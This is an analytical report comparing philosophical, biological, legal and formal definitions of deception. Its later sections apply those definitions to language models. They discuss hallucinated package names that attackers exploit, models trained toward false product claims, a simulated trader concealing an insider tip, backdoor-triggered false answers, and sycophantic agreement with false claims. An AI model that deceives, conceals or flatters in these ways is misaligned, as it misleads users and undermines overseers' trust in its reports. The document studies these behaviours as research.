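Camouflage raises the same problem without any flash. Suppose a bird inspects tree trunks, one in ten of which has a moth on it, and half the moths are easy to see while the other half match the bark. On a hundred trunks there are ten moths, and the bird sees five. The other 95 trunks look bare, but five of them have a moth. Seeing bare bark therefore lowers the probability of a moth from 0.10 to 5/95, or about 0.053. If a moth is there, its camouflage has misled the bird, and since the bird would otherwise have eaten it, this counts as deception under the signalling definition.

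Now suppose that all hundred trunks look bare, although ten of them have a moth. The probability that a given trunk has a moth stays at 0.10. The bird has learned nothing from the bare bark, so it has not been misled. Skyrms's test and the accuracy test agree here because there are only two states.

On this measure, the better camouflaged moths are in general, the less each hidden moth deceives. When one moth in ten is hidden, seeing bare bark lowers the bird's probability that a moth is present from 0.1 to 0.011. When nine in ten are hidden, it lowers the probability only to 0.091. Perfect camouflage doesn't lower it at all and so counts as no deception, though most people would expect it to be the clearest case.

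The meaning of signals is harder to use here than with the fireflies, because most of the bare bark a bird sees belongs to trees. What the bird concludes makes no difference to a tree, so there is no honest exchange to read a meaning from. According to Artiga and Paternotte, Fallis and Lewis's later paper answers this by treating a twig as a "degenerate sender" with constant interests, so that an insect that looks like a twig does copy a sender. Artiga and Paternotte prefer to say that a stick insect sends no signal, any more than a branch does, and that a definition of deception shouldn't require one. The philosopher Krstić also thinks we should give up signalling-based definitions of biological deception, and he prefers a functional one, on which a state is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead.

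Dropping the signal requirement doesn't settle the case of the moth, however. Artiga and Paternotte count keeping a receiver in a false state as deception, but not merely preventing it from acquiring a true one. So the moth deceives the bird if the camouflage maintains a mental state in the bird that amounts to "there is no prey around". If the bird has no view about prey on that trunk, the moth has only stopped it from finding out. Artiga and Paternotte suspect that some camouflage is deceptive and some isn't, and say that not much depends on the distinction.

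### The moth and the war game

With perfect camouflage, the bird is in the same position as T, the attacker in the war game, when S always defends:

| | Moth and bird | War game |
|---|---|---|
| Rare state, 1 time in 10 | A moth is on the trunk | S is weak |
| What the target sees in every state | Bare bark | S defends |
| What the target does | Flies on | Holds off |
| Probability of the rare state, before and after | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
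| What would have given the sender away | Visible wings | A retreat |

The signalling definition counts neither as deception, for the same reason. If only half of the weak senders defended and T knew it, defending would lower T's probability that S is weak to 0.053, and a weak S that defended would be deceiving T.

Under the causal-game definition, the war game counts as deception, as Sahbane and colleagues calculated, mainly because the definition tests belief by behaviour. T's estimate of the odds is exactly right, but T holds off as it would if it had seen that S was strong. Likewise, the bird flies on as it would if it had seen that there was no moth, and it would have pecked if it had seen one. By the behavioural test, the bird falsely believes that there is no moth.

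This test counts every sensible gamble that fails as a false belief. If you leave your umbrella at home on a 10% chance of rain and it rains, the test implies that you believed it would stay dry. The definition therefore has to rely on its intention condition to pick out the cases in which someone made the gamble look the way it did. A commander who mans the walls with a weak garrison plausibly did this. It is much less clear that anyone did when an animal is camouflaged on a tree trunk.

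Only an agent can intend anything in this sense, and an agent must be able to adapt if its actions have different effects. Sahbane and colleagues apply this to players in a game, and this report extends it to animals. A moth whose colouring is fixed when it emerges has no policy to adapt. It would look the same until it died even if birds began to hunt for bark-coloured wings, so it intends nothing and doesn't deceive.

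Suppose that a cuttlefish takes on the colour of the sand when a predator is near, and would stop doing so if this began to attract predators. It then meets the definition of an agent. If predators were certain to swim past anyway, it would have no reason to prefer the sand pattern to any other, so it intentionally causes them to swim past. Only the predator acts as though there were no cuttlefish. All the conditions hold, so the cuttlefish counts as a deceiver under the definition.

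The ability to change colour isn't quite enough, though. A cuttlefish that matched the sand by reflex, whatever predators did, would be adapting to the sand, not to how its colour affected them. It would be in the same position as the moth, and so would a *Photuris* female that kept flashing even if males stopped coming.

We could also count the process that made the moth as part of the sender, as with the agent that learned in training to skip NumPy. An individual moth can't change colour if birds hunt differently, but its lineage would over many generations. On this reading, moths and fireflies deceive as much as cuttlefish do. But it is strange to ask whether a lineage lacks the belief that there is no moth on a particular trunk. The signalling and functional definitions don't need to include the lineage in the sender, because for them it is enough that selection favours the trait.

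The contrast between moth and cuttlefish also matters for Sobel's definition, which compares a message with another that the sender could have sent. A cuttlefish could have shown itself, and the predator would then have been certain it was there. If one patch of sand in ten has a cuttlefish on it, as with the moths, camouflage leaves the predator thinking there is only a one in ten chance of a cuttlefish, so the cuttlefish deceives. A moth does not deceive on this definition because it had no other message available. The predatory firefly does if she has a flash of her own that males would recognise.

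### Deception that the target expects

The predatory firefly's flash stopped misleading males once they adjusted their responses to the predators' habits. Similarly, in Lang and colleagues' model, no policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a truly optimal policy if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly from it.

In both cases, the errors average out to zero. With the payoffs used above, a male that sees a flash values the approach at 1.3. Two flashes in three come from a mate, and he gets 8, so he has underestimated the approach by 6.7. One in three comes from a predator, and he gets −12, so he has overestimated it by 13.3. Each kind of error averages 4.4 per flash, so they cancel, but a male that meets a predator is still harmed.

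A sender's policy can also hurt a target that isn't fooled on average. In the war game, T knows that a weak S defends, but it earns 0.9 on average, compared with the 1 it would earn against an honest S. Similarly, a bird that knows all about camouflage still misses moths it would have eaten if they had been visible.

Expecting deception doesn't by itself prevent it, even on the accuracy test. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* raises the issue through an executive in the book *Moral Mazes*, who asked whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows that he and his colleagues lie all the time. Suppose that one predatory firefly in five copies the mating flash and every male knows it. A male that sees a flash lowers his probability for a predator from 1/6 to 1/11, so a predator that flashes still misleads him. Fallis and Lewis themselves insist that deception should be possible at the poker table between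 players who know that bluffing goes on. The firefly's flash counts as non-deceptive on the accuracy test because predators flash as reliably as mates do, so a flash no longer favours either.

The result also assumes that the receiver's responses have adapted to current conditions. Artiga and Paternotte cite research on mimics that persist in places where the species they copy doesn't live, for example because one of the two has moved. If *Photinus* females disappeared from an area and the predators stayed, every flash would come from a predator. A male adapted to this would never approach a flash, but a male whose responses had evolved among real females would keep approaching, and the flash would mislead him as badly as the first mutant's did. The signalling definition's verdict may therefore depend on whether we use the probabilities a perfectly adapted receiver would have or the ones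 the actual animal acts on.

### What the target would have known

One could reply that the accuracy test uses the wrong baseline. It compares the bird's probability that a moth is present before and after the bird sees bare bark. Perhaps the baseline should be what that probability would have been if the moth had not hidden. A visible moth would have raised it to 1, and the hidden one leaves it at 0.10. This alternative baseline also makes the weak S a deceiver, because a retreat would have made T certain that S was weak.

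But this baseline is as broad as Chisholm and Feehan's category, and it again counts a poker player who hides her cards as a deceiver.

We could restrict the baseline to senders that imitate something. The moth copies bark and the weak garrison copies a strong one, but a face-down card copies nothing. On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, colouring that breaks up an animal's outline isn't mimicry because it has no model, and they leave open the case of transparent butterflies. But a moth that looks like bark and a moth that crawls under a loose piece of bark leave the bird with the same beliefs. If only one of them deceives the bird, the difference must be in how the bird comes to be wrong.

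Another restriction borrows from the causal-game test of intention. It takes as its baseline what the sender would have done if the target's response had been guaranteed. A weak S that was sure to escape attack would retreat and reveal its weakness, so by defending it hides a weakness it would otherwise have shown. A poker player whose opponents were sure to fold would still have no reason to turn her cards over. This distinguishes the bluffing garrison from the face-down cards, but it gives no baseline for the moth, which would look the same regardless.

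None of these baselines captures the firefly's deception by accuracy alone. If males were sure to come anyway, a predator would have no need to flash, so the natural baseline is a predator that stays dark. If no predators flashed, two-thirds of areas would be dark and a quarter of those would contain a predator, so a male looking at a dark area would give a predator a probability of 1/4. When every predator flashes, a male who sees a flash gives a predator a probability of 1/3. Her flash therefore leaves him better informed about the danger than her silence would have. But it deceives him about the presence of a mate, to which he gives a probability of 2/3 when he sees the flash and would give 0 in the dark.

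## Accidental falsehood and reckless guessing

Camouflage and mimicry persist because they benefit the organisms that use them, but people and machines also mislead others by mistake. Under a definition that counts mistakes as deception, anyone who misreads a timetable and passes on the wrong time is a deceiver. The traditional and causal-game definitions exclude mistakes by requiring an intention. Skyrms's definition and the functional one instead require a benefit to the sender. Sobel's definition, deceptive inflation and belief misalignment require neither, so they do not distinguish errors from deception.

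### A misleading signal that does not pay

Fallis and Lewis test the benefit condition on the mating game with two types of female. An amphibious female who sends M1, the signal terrestrial females use more often, meets Skyrms's formula, but the signal pays her poorly. Here is everything she sends:

| Signal | How often she sends it | Where the male takes her | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3/8 | Dry land | 4 |
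| M2 | 3/8 | Water | 0 |
| M3 | 1/4 | Beach | 12 |

Her average payoff is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5. A signal spreads only if its payoff is above this average, and M1's is below it, so selection would gradually remove M1. Skyrms's comparison explains why she sends M1 rather than M2, which reveals her type, but not why she sends M1 rather than M3.

One could reply that selection acts on whole strategies, since a signal only means something as part of a system, and Fallis and Lewis check this too. Terrestrial females get 12 whichever signal they send, so the misleading strategy averages 8.25 over the two types. If every female revealed her type, the average would be 6. If they all always sent the same signal, the male would always choose the beach and the average would be 12. Females who had always been honest would therefore gain by switching to the misleading strategy, but females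 who had always sent the same signal would lose. Skyrms's formula does not depend on which they did before, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading signal may be an accident.

They don't claim that it must be one, and a small change to their numbers can alter the verdict. Suppose both types sent M3 a fifth of the time instead of a quarter, and amphibious females sent M2 correspondingly more often. The male would respond to each signal as before, but an amphibious female's average payoff would fall to 3.9. M1's payoff would then be above the average, so M1 would spread for a while, until M3 overtook it. So the signal can go from accident to deception and back although the female sends it equally often and gets the same payoff from it.

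The causal-game test of intention has a similar weakness. Its verdict on whether the female intends the male's choice depends on the reference policy, much as Fallis and Lewis's answer depends on what the females did before. She has a reason to send M1 rather than reveal her type, because M1 gets the male to dry land, but she has no reason to send M1 rather than M3.

### Three shop assistants

In these games the sender always sees the true state, so she can send an unprofitable signal but can't be ignorant. Many real errors come from ignorance. Imagine a customer who asks whether a tent is waterproof. It leaks, but the assistant says that it is waterproof, and the customer buys it. There are three assistants who might have served her:

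- Nora believes that the tent is waterproof, because the label says so.
- Felix knows that it leaks, because customers have returned it to him.
- Dana has no idea. She says yes about every tent because customers who hear yes tend to buy.

All three want the sale, and the customer ends up with the same false belief. The verdicts are:

| Definition | Nora (believes it) | Felix (disbelieves it) | Dana (guesses) |
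|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, in Mahon's form | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |
| Traditional, in Carson's form | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
| Causal-game | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
| Functional (Chen and colleagues) | Not deception | Deception | Unclear |
| Sobel | Deception | Deception | Deception |

Mahon's form requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false, so Dana, like Nora, doesn't count as a deceiver. Carson's form and the causal-game definition require only that the deceiver not believe the claim, so Dana counts as a deceiver, as Felix does. The functional definition depends on whether the customer's belief is out of line with the sender's, but Dana has no belief to compare it with. Under Sobel's definition, Dana deceives because answering "no" would have left the customer closer to the truth.

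Skyrms's signalling definition gives the oddest result. Suppose that half of all tents leak and one label in ten is wrong. If the customer knows each assistant's habits, a yes from Felix or Dana leaves her probability of a leak at 50%, because they say yes about every tent. A yes from Nora lowers it to 10%, so only Nora, who is honest, misleads her. If the customer can't tell the assistants apart and is equally likely to meet any of them, a yes from any of them lowers the probability to 42%, and all three mislead her equally. The definition then classes all three as deceivers, provided that the customer still buys the tent.

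The causal-game definition's grouping of Dana with Felix is also less secure than the table suggests. Dana would have said yes whatever she had seen, so by the behavioural test she has no identifiable belief. Suppose another guesser also says yes, and would have said yes after seeing the tent keep out the rain but no after seeing it leak. By the test she believes that the tent is waterproof, though she would say she has no idea. She therefore belongs with Nora, and the definition counts a guesser as deceptive only if she would have said the same thing whatever she knew.

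Replacing "does not believe it" with "believes it false" wouldn't help if we kept the behavioural test. Felix also says yes about every tent, so his sales talk doesn't show a belief either way. We would have to look at another of his decisions, such as whether he takes this tent on his own wet holidays.

### The reckless speaker in law

Under section 15 of England's *Theft Act 1968*, a person who dishonestly obtained someone's property by deception, intending to keep it from them permanently, could go to prison for up to ten years. The section defined deception as "any deception (whether deliberate or reckless)" by words or conduct. A speaker was reckless if he knew that what he said might be untrue. Dana, who knows that she doesn't know whether her claim is true, would have met this definition, and Nora would not.

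The definition was circular, since it explained deception as any deception. It settled a doubtful case, reckless guessing, and otherwise kept the word's ordinary meaning. Parliament included reckless guesses because the section protected property, and a customer who parts with her money because of a guess loses as much as one who parts with it because of a lie. Parliament could also use a broad definition because the other conditions, dishonesty and the intention to deprive, protected innocent people. The causal-game definition similarly combines a weak condition on belief with a condition on intention that excludes accidents.

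The civil law had already taken the same position in *Derry v Peek*, an 1889 case about a company's prospectus. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or without caring whether it is true. The second condition is almost identical to Carson's clause. Carelessness alone was not enough, so Nora would not be liable for fraud even if she should have checked the label.

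Parliament repealed the deception offences with effect from 2007, but reckless guessers can still be liable. According to the Home Office's notes on the *Fraud Act 2006*, a representation is false if it is wrong or misleading and its maker knows that it is or might be. The new offence of fraud by false representation no longer requires anyone to be deceived. Someone who dishonestly pays with another person's credit card commits it even if the shopkeeper doesn't care whose card it is. The law now covers attempts to deceive whether or not they succeed, which suits its purpose better but makes it useless as an account of the ordinary concept of deception.

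According to the notes, a representation can also concern a person's state of mind, so Dana's answer can be described another way. By saying yes without qualification, she implies that she knows something about the tent. This is false, she knows it is false, and she needs the customer to believe it. So she deceives the customer about her own knowledge, even on Mahon's strict form of the definition, whether or not she also deceives them about the tent.

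### Bullshit and confident fabrication

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. He would have put Nora and Felix together, because what they know about the tent matters to both of them, and Dana in a separate group. His distinction does not depend on whether the claim is false, since a bullshitter can be right by luck.

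*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this to language models and to any other process that produces assertions and is rewarded for sounding convincing, whether or not the assertions are accurate. On this view, there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. That would include the confident fabrications called hallucinations, such as citations of papers that don't exist.

Such fabrications are systematic. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), researchers took 199,840 responses from five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the software packages named in them against two public registries. All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker can register some of these names and wait for programmers to install the packages. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

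When five models suggest the same nonexistent package, the falsehood is not accidental in the everyday sense. Occasionally a criminal gains from it, but the models don't, unless we count rewards in training. The causal-game test probably classes it as honest error. By the behavioural test, a model believes that the package exists if it would have suggested another one after checking the registry and finding no such package.

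Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares *p*, the probability that a model gives to a statement when asked a multiple-choice question about it, with *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|, where r = (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>) / σ<sub>p</sub> × √(q(1 − q))

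Here μ<sub>1</sub> is the average belief in the statements the model asserts and μ<sub>0</sub> in those it denies, σ<sub>p</sub> is the spread of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it asserts. The index is near 0 if assertions follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of its beliefs would also score 0, but its correlation would be −1, whereas a sincere model's would be positive. The index thus distinguishes honest mistakes, in which a model reports an inaccurate belief, from what Liang and colleagues call bullshit hallucinations, in which it disregards its belief.

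They used 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer shop. For the cheapest product in each, the assistant's information indicated that it had the feature the customer wanted, indicated that it lacked the feature, or left the question open. They tested a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training it on human approval, and recorded how often it told the customer that the product had the feature:

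| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Training left most of the beliefs elicited by the multiple-choice questions unchanged, so Liang and colleagues attribute the rise to a loss of commitment to reporting the truth. They used older and much smaller models than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

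The index misclassifies Felix, however. Suppose he sells ten tents, knows that five leak, and admits it about only one of them. His average belief that a tent is waterproof is 5/9 for the nine he calls waterproof and 0 for the other, which gives a correlation of 0.33 and an index of 0.67. He knows the truth about every tent but scores as largely indifferent to it, and the positive correlation places him closer to sincere than to lying. Only a seller who reversed everything, even telling customers that the good tents leak, would score as a liar. After training, the assistant claimed the feature in 67.9% of the cases where its information ruled the feature out. That looks more like Felix than like Dana, but we can't tell which it is from a rise in the index.

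The three versions of each scenario allow a rough use of the causal-game test, which Liang and colleagues don't attempt. An assistant that guesses yes when it has no information about a feature believes its guess, in the behavioural sense, if it would have withdrawn it on learning that the feature was missing. If the assistant's answer to each version is fixed, then after training it must have said yes in at least 52.4% of scenarios both when it had no information and when its information showed that the feature was missing. At least 62% of its guesses would therefore have stayed the same if it had known the feature was missing. Before training, at least 44% would have changed. Training therefore made the assistant guess more often, and made it more like Dana than like the guesser who would have admitted the leak.

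Liang and colleagues count every yes in the lower two rows of the table as deceptive. For the middle row, this is stricter than any definition that requires a false belief, because the product may have had the feature.

### Finding out what the speaker believes

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models usually take the opposite view of guessing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which require the model to believe that its statement is false, so a guess does not count as a lie. This belief is hard to establish. Sometimes researchers can show it from the conversation, because the model has just read the relevant fact. Otherwise they may rely on the model having done well in training that required it to learn the fact. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that different states of belief can produce the same behaviour, so no behavioural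 test is conclusive. They also warn that a model trained to give false answers may do so by reflex, with no sign that it knows they are false.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) avoids the question of belief by looking at the model's instructions. It defines the hallucination rate as the probability of a false answer to a simple question, and the lying rate as the probability of a false answer when the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. The lying rate only works for questions the model can answer. If the model gets 10% of questions wrong anyway, some of its "lies" will be answers it would have got wrong without a reason to lie.

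### A confession by coin flip

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to determine whether it says it will trade on insider information, and another to determine whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says that it will trade and will not admit it. Someone who saw only that run would take the system for a scheming trader, but the coin flips are independent, and nothing in the system selects concealment for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov argues that weighting the coins towards concealment would not change this, because the bias would come from whoever chose the coins.

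Under Skyrms's definition, the machine also doesn't deceive a user who knows how it works, because its reports are independent of what it does and so can't change her probabilities. It doesn't deceive under the causal-game definition either, because a coin, like a fixed script, doesn't adapt and so intends nothing. The coin does meet that definition's condition on belief, as any system without beliefs does. However, the machine shows deceptive inflation relative to one that always confesses if the user takes a missing confession to mean that no trade took place.

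Shkolnikov sets out what an experiment has to establish before it can attribute more than this to a language model. A model produces text by giving a score to each possible next word and then, usually, picking one partly at random. An experimenter therefore has to show that:

1. the model had settled on the thing it is supposed to be hiding before anyone asked about it;
2. its scores favoured the false answer, so that the falsehood was not just an unlucky pick;
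3. they favoured it because misleading the recipient would bring an advantage;
4. the strategy came from the model, if the claim is that it did, and not from the prompt or the training data.

He tested each step on two models whose scores he could read, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he told them to secretly choose one of ten numbers and later asked which they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. The models had made no choice, so a wrong or changing answer was neither a lie nor a lapse of memory. When he wrote the secret choice into the prompt, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%. In another experiment, a random selector between a true and a false answer returned the false one about 53% of the time, although the models' scores usually favoured the true one.

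For the third step he used a story in which an automated trader called Alpha receives an illegal tip and later reports to a manager. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, whereas a coin flip would not depend on what the manager knows. The size of this effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

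The fourth step was inconclusive. Giving Alpha a motive for concealment had much less effect than telling it to conceal the tip. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments do not settle whether the models have deceptive aims of their own. He is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but its second and third steps are a reasonable minimum test for distinguishing error from deception.

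The fourth step adds a requirement that none of the definitions includes. Felix would be just as much a deceiver if his manager had taught him the trick. If training adjusted the weights on the coins until concealment was beneficial, the functional definition would count the result as deception, even though the bias came from outside.

### Where recent work draws the line

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whether or not it is intended to, so errors can count as well as lies. They then grade deception by how far a goal explains it. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack information and produce a plausible claim. It may have seen contrary evidence but agree with the user because training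 rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

They call the first two behavioural deception and the last strategic deception. For strategic deception, they require evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and selects the output for that reason. The classification applies to the best explanation of the output, not to the output itself, and new evidence can change it.

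Shi and colleagues' example has counterparts of Dana and Felix but none of Nora. A model that had learned from bad sources that the supplement works, and reported this faithfully, would also spread a false belief systematically, so it would count as deceptive too. Shi and colleagues defend the breadth of the definition on practical grounds, since users need protection from misleading output whatever causes it. The drawback is that calling a system deceptive no longer tells a developer what to fix. They acknowledge that behavioural deception calls for better training signals and strategic deception for limits on the system's objectives, so they have to use the distinction between the two to separate cases that other definitions separate by intention.

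They also classified 50 existing tests of deception in language models. All 50 test fabrication, 29 concern behavioural deception, nine test omission, and only three touch on true but misleading statements. A model's score on a typical deception test may therefore mostly reflect how often it is wrong.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a deceptive response as one that systematically misleads in the service of an objective other than informing the user, which excludes ordinary errors. A second model reads each question, the reasoning and the answer, and flags a response only if it finds sufficient evidence of deliberate misrepresentation, so a guess normally counts as an error.

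Three models answered questions from three collections, under instructions that ranged from answering normally to stating a falsehood with maximum certainty. After each answer, the model rated from 0 to 1 how likely the answer was to be correct (called belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer (called commitment). When the instructions asked for a falsehood but did not demand maximum certainty, average belief in the flagged answers was between 0.05 and 0.115. The lowest possible rating is 0.05, so the models rated these answers about as unlikely to be true as the scale allows. Average commitment to the same answers was between 0.21 and 0.52. Demanding maximum certainty raised commitment to between 0.59 and 0.85 and barely changed belief.

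Commitment matters because it affects the audience. Readers who compared two deceptive answers to the same question preferred to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time. But belief is the better guide to deception. Asad and colleagues measured the chance that a deceptive answer has a lower belief rating than a non-deceptive one. For answers that nobody had asked the model to falsify, it reached 0.88 for one model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It reached 0.99 when they included falsehoods the instructions had asked for, although differences between the instructions may account for part of that.

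These results distinguish Felix from Nora better than they distinguish Dana from either. The flagged answers are by definition those with signs of deliberate misrepresentation, so low belief in them is partly expected. A guesser should report middling belief and high commitment, but the study doesn't isolate such cases.

Asad and colleagues also tested models in a position like Nora's. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the question contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of the models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, similar to the ratings for correct answers. If we trust the ratings, the models believed what they said, so a definition with any condition on the sender's belief would not count them as deceptive. The person who planted the trigger may still have deceived the user, just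 as someone who misprinted Nora's label on purpose would have deceived the customer through her.

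## Sycophancy and white lies

Unlike the customer who asked whether the tent was waterproof, people who consult a chatbot often have an opinion and let it show. Sycophancy is agreeing with people, or praising them, because it pleases them. Research on sycophancy in language models mostly covers factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim that it would have rejected if the user had not seemed to support it.

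*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy more broadly. A reply is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as an opinion or a claim to expertise, and the reply moves towards that cue in a way that makes it less accurate, cautious or independent. In one example, a student writes that her adviser is overreacting and that her introduction is clear enough for a top conference. A reply that praises the introduction's strengths and suggests another look before she submits it is merely polite, while one that calls the adviser too cautious and advises against further work is sycophantic. When three people applied the conditions to 48 test items, their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

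Sycophancy fits the definitions of deception badly. The user often held the false belief before the model spoke, so the model didn't cause it. Praise may be neither true nor false. "What a fascinating question" describes nothing anyone could check, and if it misleads, it probably misleads the user about what the speaker thinks. The flattering answer may also be correct, since a model that agrees with everyone will agree with users who are right, and they will come away with true beliefs. Li and colleagues still count such a reply as sycophantic if the model gave up its own judgment to please the user, but any definition of deception that requires a false belief excludes it.

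### Two users and one false claim

An invented example shows how the definitions treat a user who is already wrong. Ines and Omar each tell a chatbot that antibiotics cure colds, which is false. The chatbot agrees, as it does with everybody. Ines gives the claim a probability of 0.8. She thinks the chatbot confirms 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so its agreement multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, from 4 to 9, raising her probability to 0.9. If the chatbot had contradicted her, it would have fallen to 0.4. Omar is already certain, so nothing the chatbot says will change his mind.

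| | Before | After agreement | After a contradiction | Brier score, before and after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.28, then 1.62 |
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00, then 2.00 |

The chatbot has misled Ines on both Skyrms's test and the accuracy test. If it gains from her approval and she would have done better knowing the truth, it has deceived her under the signalling definition. It has not misled Omar, although his beliefs are further from the truth than hers. Ines's case seems realistic. According to *SWAY* (2026), Batista and Griffiths found that sycophantic models make users more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

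Sobel's definition gives the same pair of verdicts for a different reason. Ines's final beliefs are a mixture of one-sixth the beliefs she would have held if the chatbot had contradicted her and five-sixths certainty in the falsehood, so the chatbot's agreement is deceptive. Omar ignores whatever the chatbot says, so it can't deceive him. Belief misalignment reverses the ranking because it doesn't account for their initial beliefs. Ines ends up 0.9 from the truth and Omar 1, so the chatbot scores worse for its conversation with Omar, even though he was just as wrong before it began.

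Most people who call themselves certain are less rigid than Omar. Suppose his confidence would have dropped to 0.5 if the chatbot had contradicted him. Its agreement still doesn't change his confidence, so the signalling definition gives the same verdict as before. But the definition that Shi and colleagues use also covers maintaining a false belief, and the chatbot's agreement maintains one that Omar would otherwise have doubted. Chisholm and Feehan also count letting someone continue in a false belief as deception.

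The causal-game definition gives the same verdict whichever user the chatbot is talking to. The user's decision is whether to rate the reply thumbs up or thumbs down, and the reference policy is a chatbot that reports what the evidence supports. Suppose the chatbot agrees in order to get a good rating. If that rating were guaranteed, it would have no reason to agree rather than be accurate, so it intentionally causes the rating. Omar rates the reply as he would if he had seen that antibiotics cure colds, and he would have given it a thumbs down if he had seen that they don't, so he has a false belief in the behavioural sense. The chatbot agrees with every claim, so it has no belief that this one is true. All the conditions for deception hold, and the same reasoning applies to Ines.

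| Definition | Ines | Omar, deaf to correction | Omar, open to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling, with Skyrms's test or the accuracy test | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Sobel | Deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Shi and colleagues | Deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Causal-game | Deception | Deception | Deception |

Under the causal-game definition, the sender need not cause the false belief, which is also why the shopkeeper who cut the price of an umbrella counted as a deceiver. That looked like a defect in the shopkeeper's case, but it is more welcome here because the chatbot endorsed Omar's false claim. Yet the definition doesn't require an endorsement. If Omar had only asked for a timetable for taking his leftover antibiotics, and the chatbot had drawn one up to please him, it would count as deceiving him just as much. Li and colleagues would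 probably call that reply sycophantic too, since they list accepting and building on a user's flawed assumption as one of the main forms of sycophancy.

Still, deceiving someone normally means having an effect on them, and the chatbot had no effect on the Omar who can't be moved. One can lie to him or flatter him without deceiving him in this sense. The case for calling it deception anyway is that the chatbot treats both users alike and can't tell which of them will listen.

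### Agreeing with anything, or being persuaded

The causal-game verdict depends on the assumption that the chatbot agrees with everyone. A second chatbot might instead treat what users tell it as evidence, but give it too much weight. It tells Ines that antibiotics cure colds because she said so, but would have told her the opposite if it had read a medical review first. By the behavioural test it believes the claim, since the review would have changed its answer. The definition therefore counts it as sincere and not deceptive, even though Ines's probability for the claim rises to 0.9, as it did with the first chatbot.

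A third chatbot might recognise that the claim is false and agree anyway. It would behave like the first with Ines, so the behavioural test can't distinguish them. Applying Mahon's strict form of the traditional definition would require looking inside the model for a belief that the claim is false.

Researchers have found some support for each description. The best example of a model that agrees with anything is in Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026). He told Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to act as a friend in a casual conversation. For each of 25 topics, he gave it one opinion in 20 conversations and the opposite opinion in 20 others, and asked each time whether it agreed. On seven topics the model mostly agreed with both sides, on average 93% of the time. Five of these were pairs such as cats and dogs or tea and coffee, one was about classical music, and one,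 about sugar, came from his list of common misconceptions. On plain matters of fact, such as the shape of the Earth, the model agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time.

Asking the model about both sides of a question changes the verdict on some answers. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the reverse, so by the behavioural test it has a view about books and was not just flattering the user. By the same test it has no view about cats. But most of the topics on which it had no view also had no factual answer, so the user could not be wrong about them.

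Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that on factual questions models are more like the chatbot that is persuaded. They tested four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on multiple-choice exam questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. They then added a statement supporting a wrong option and varied its source. The models often gave way to the user, but far more often to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer was more likely to follow the source that looked more trustworthy. These models respond to evidence for and against a claim, which is roughly what the behavioural test requires of a believer.

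Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. *BASIL* (2025) made the same comparison and also found that the user's belief shifted the models' stated beliefs more than a third party's did.

One of their experiments nearly tests for intention. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. A model that agrees to win the user's approval has no reason to agree when the user won't see the answer. Yet the false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Taken at face value, this means the models did not agree because of how the user would react, so their agreement fails the intention condition and does not count as deception under the causal-game definition. The result also counts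 against what Shi and colleagues call strategic sycophancy, in which a model agrees because it represents agreement as a way to get good ratings.

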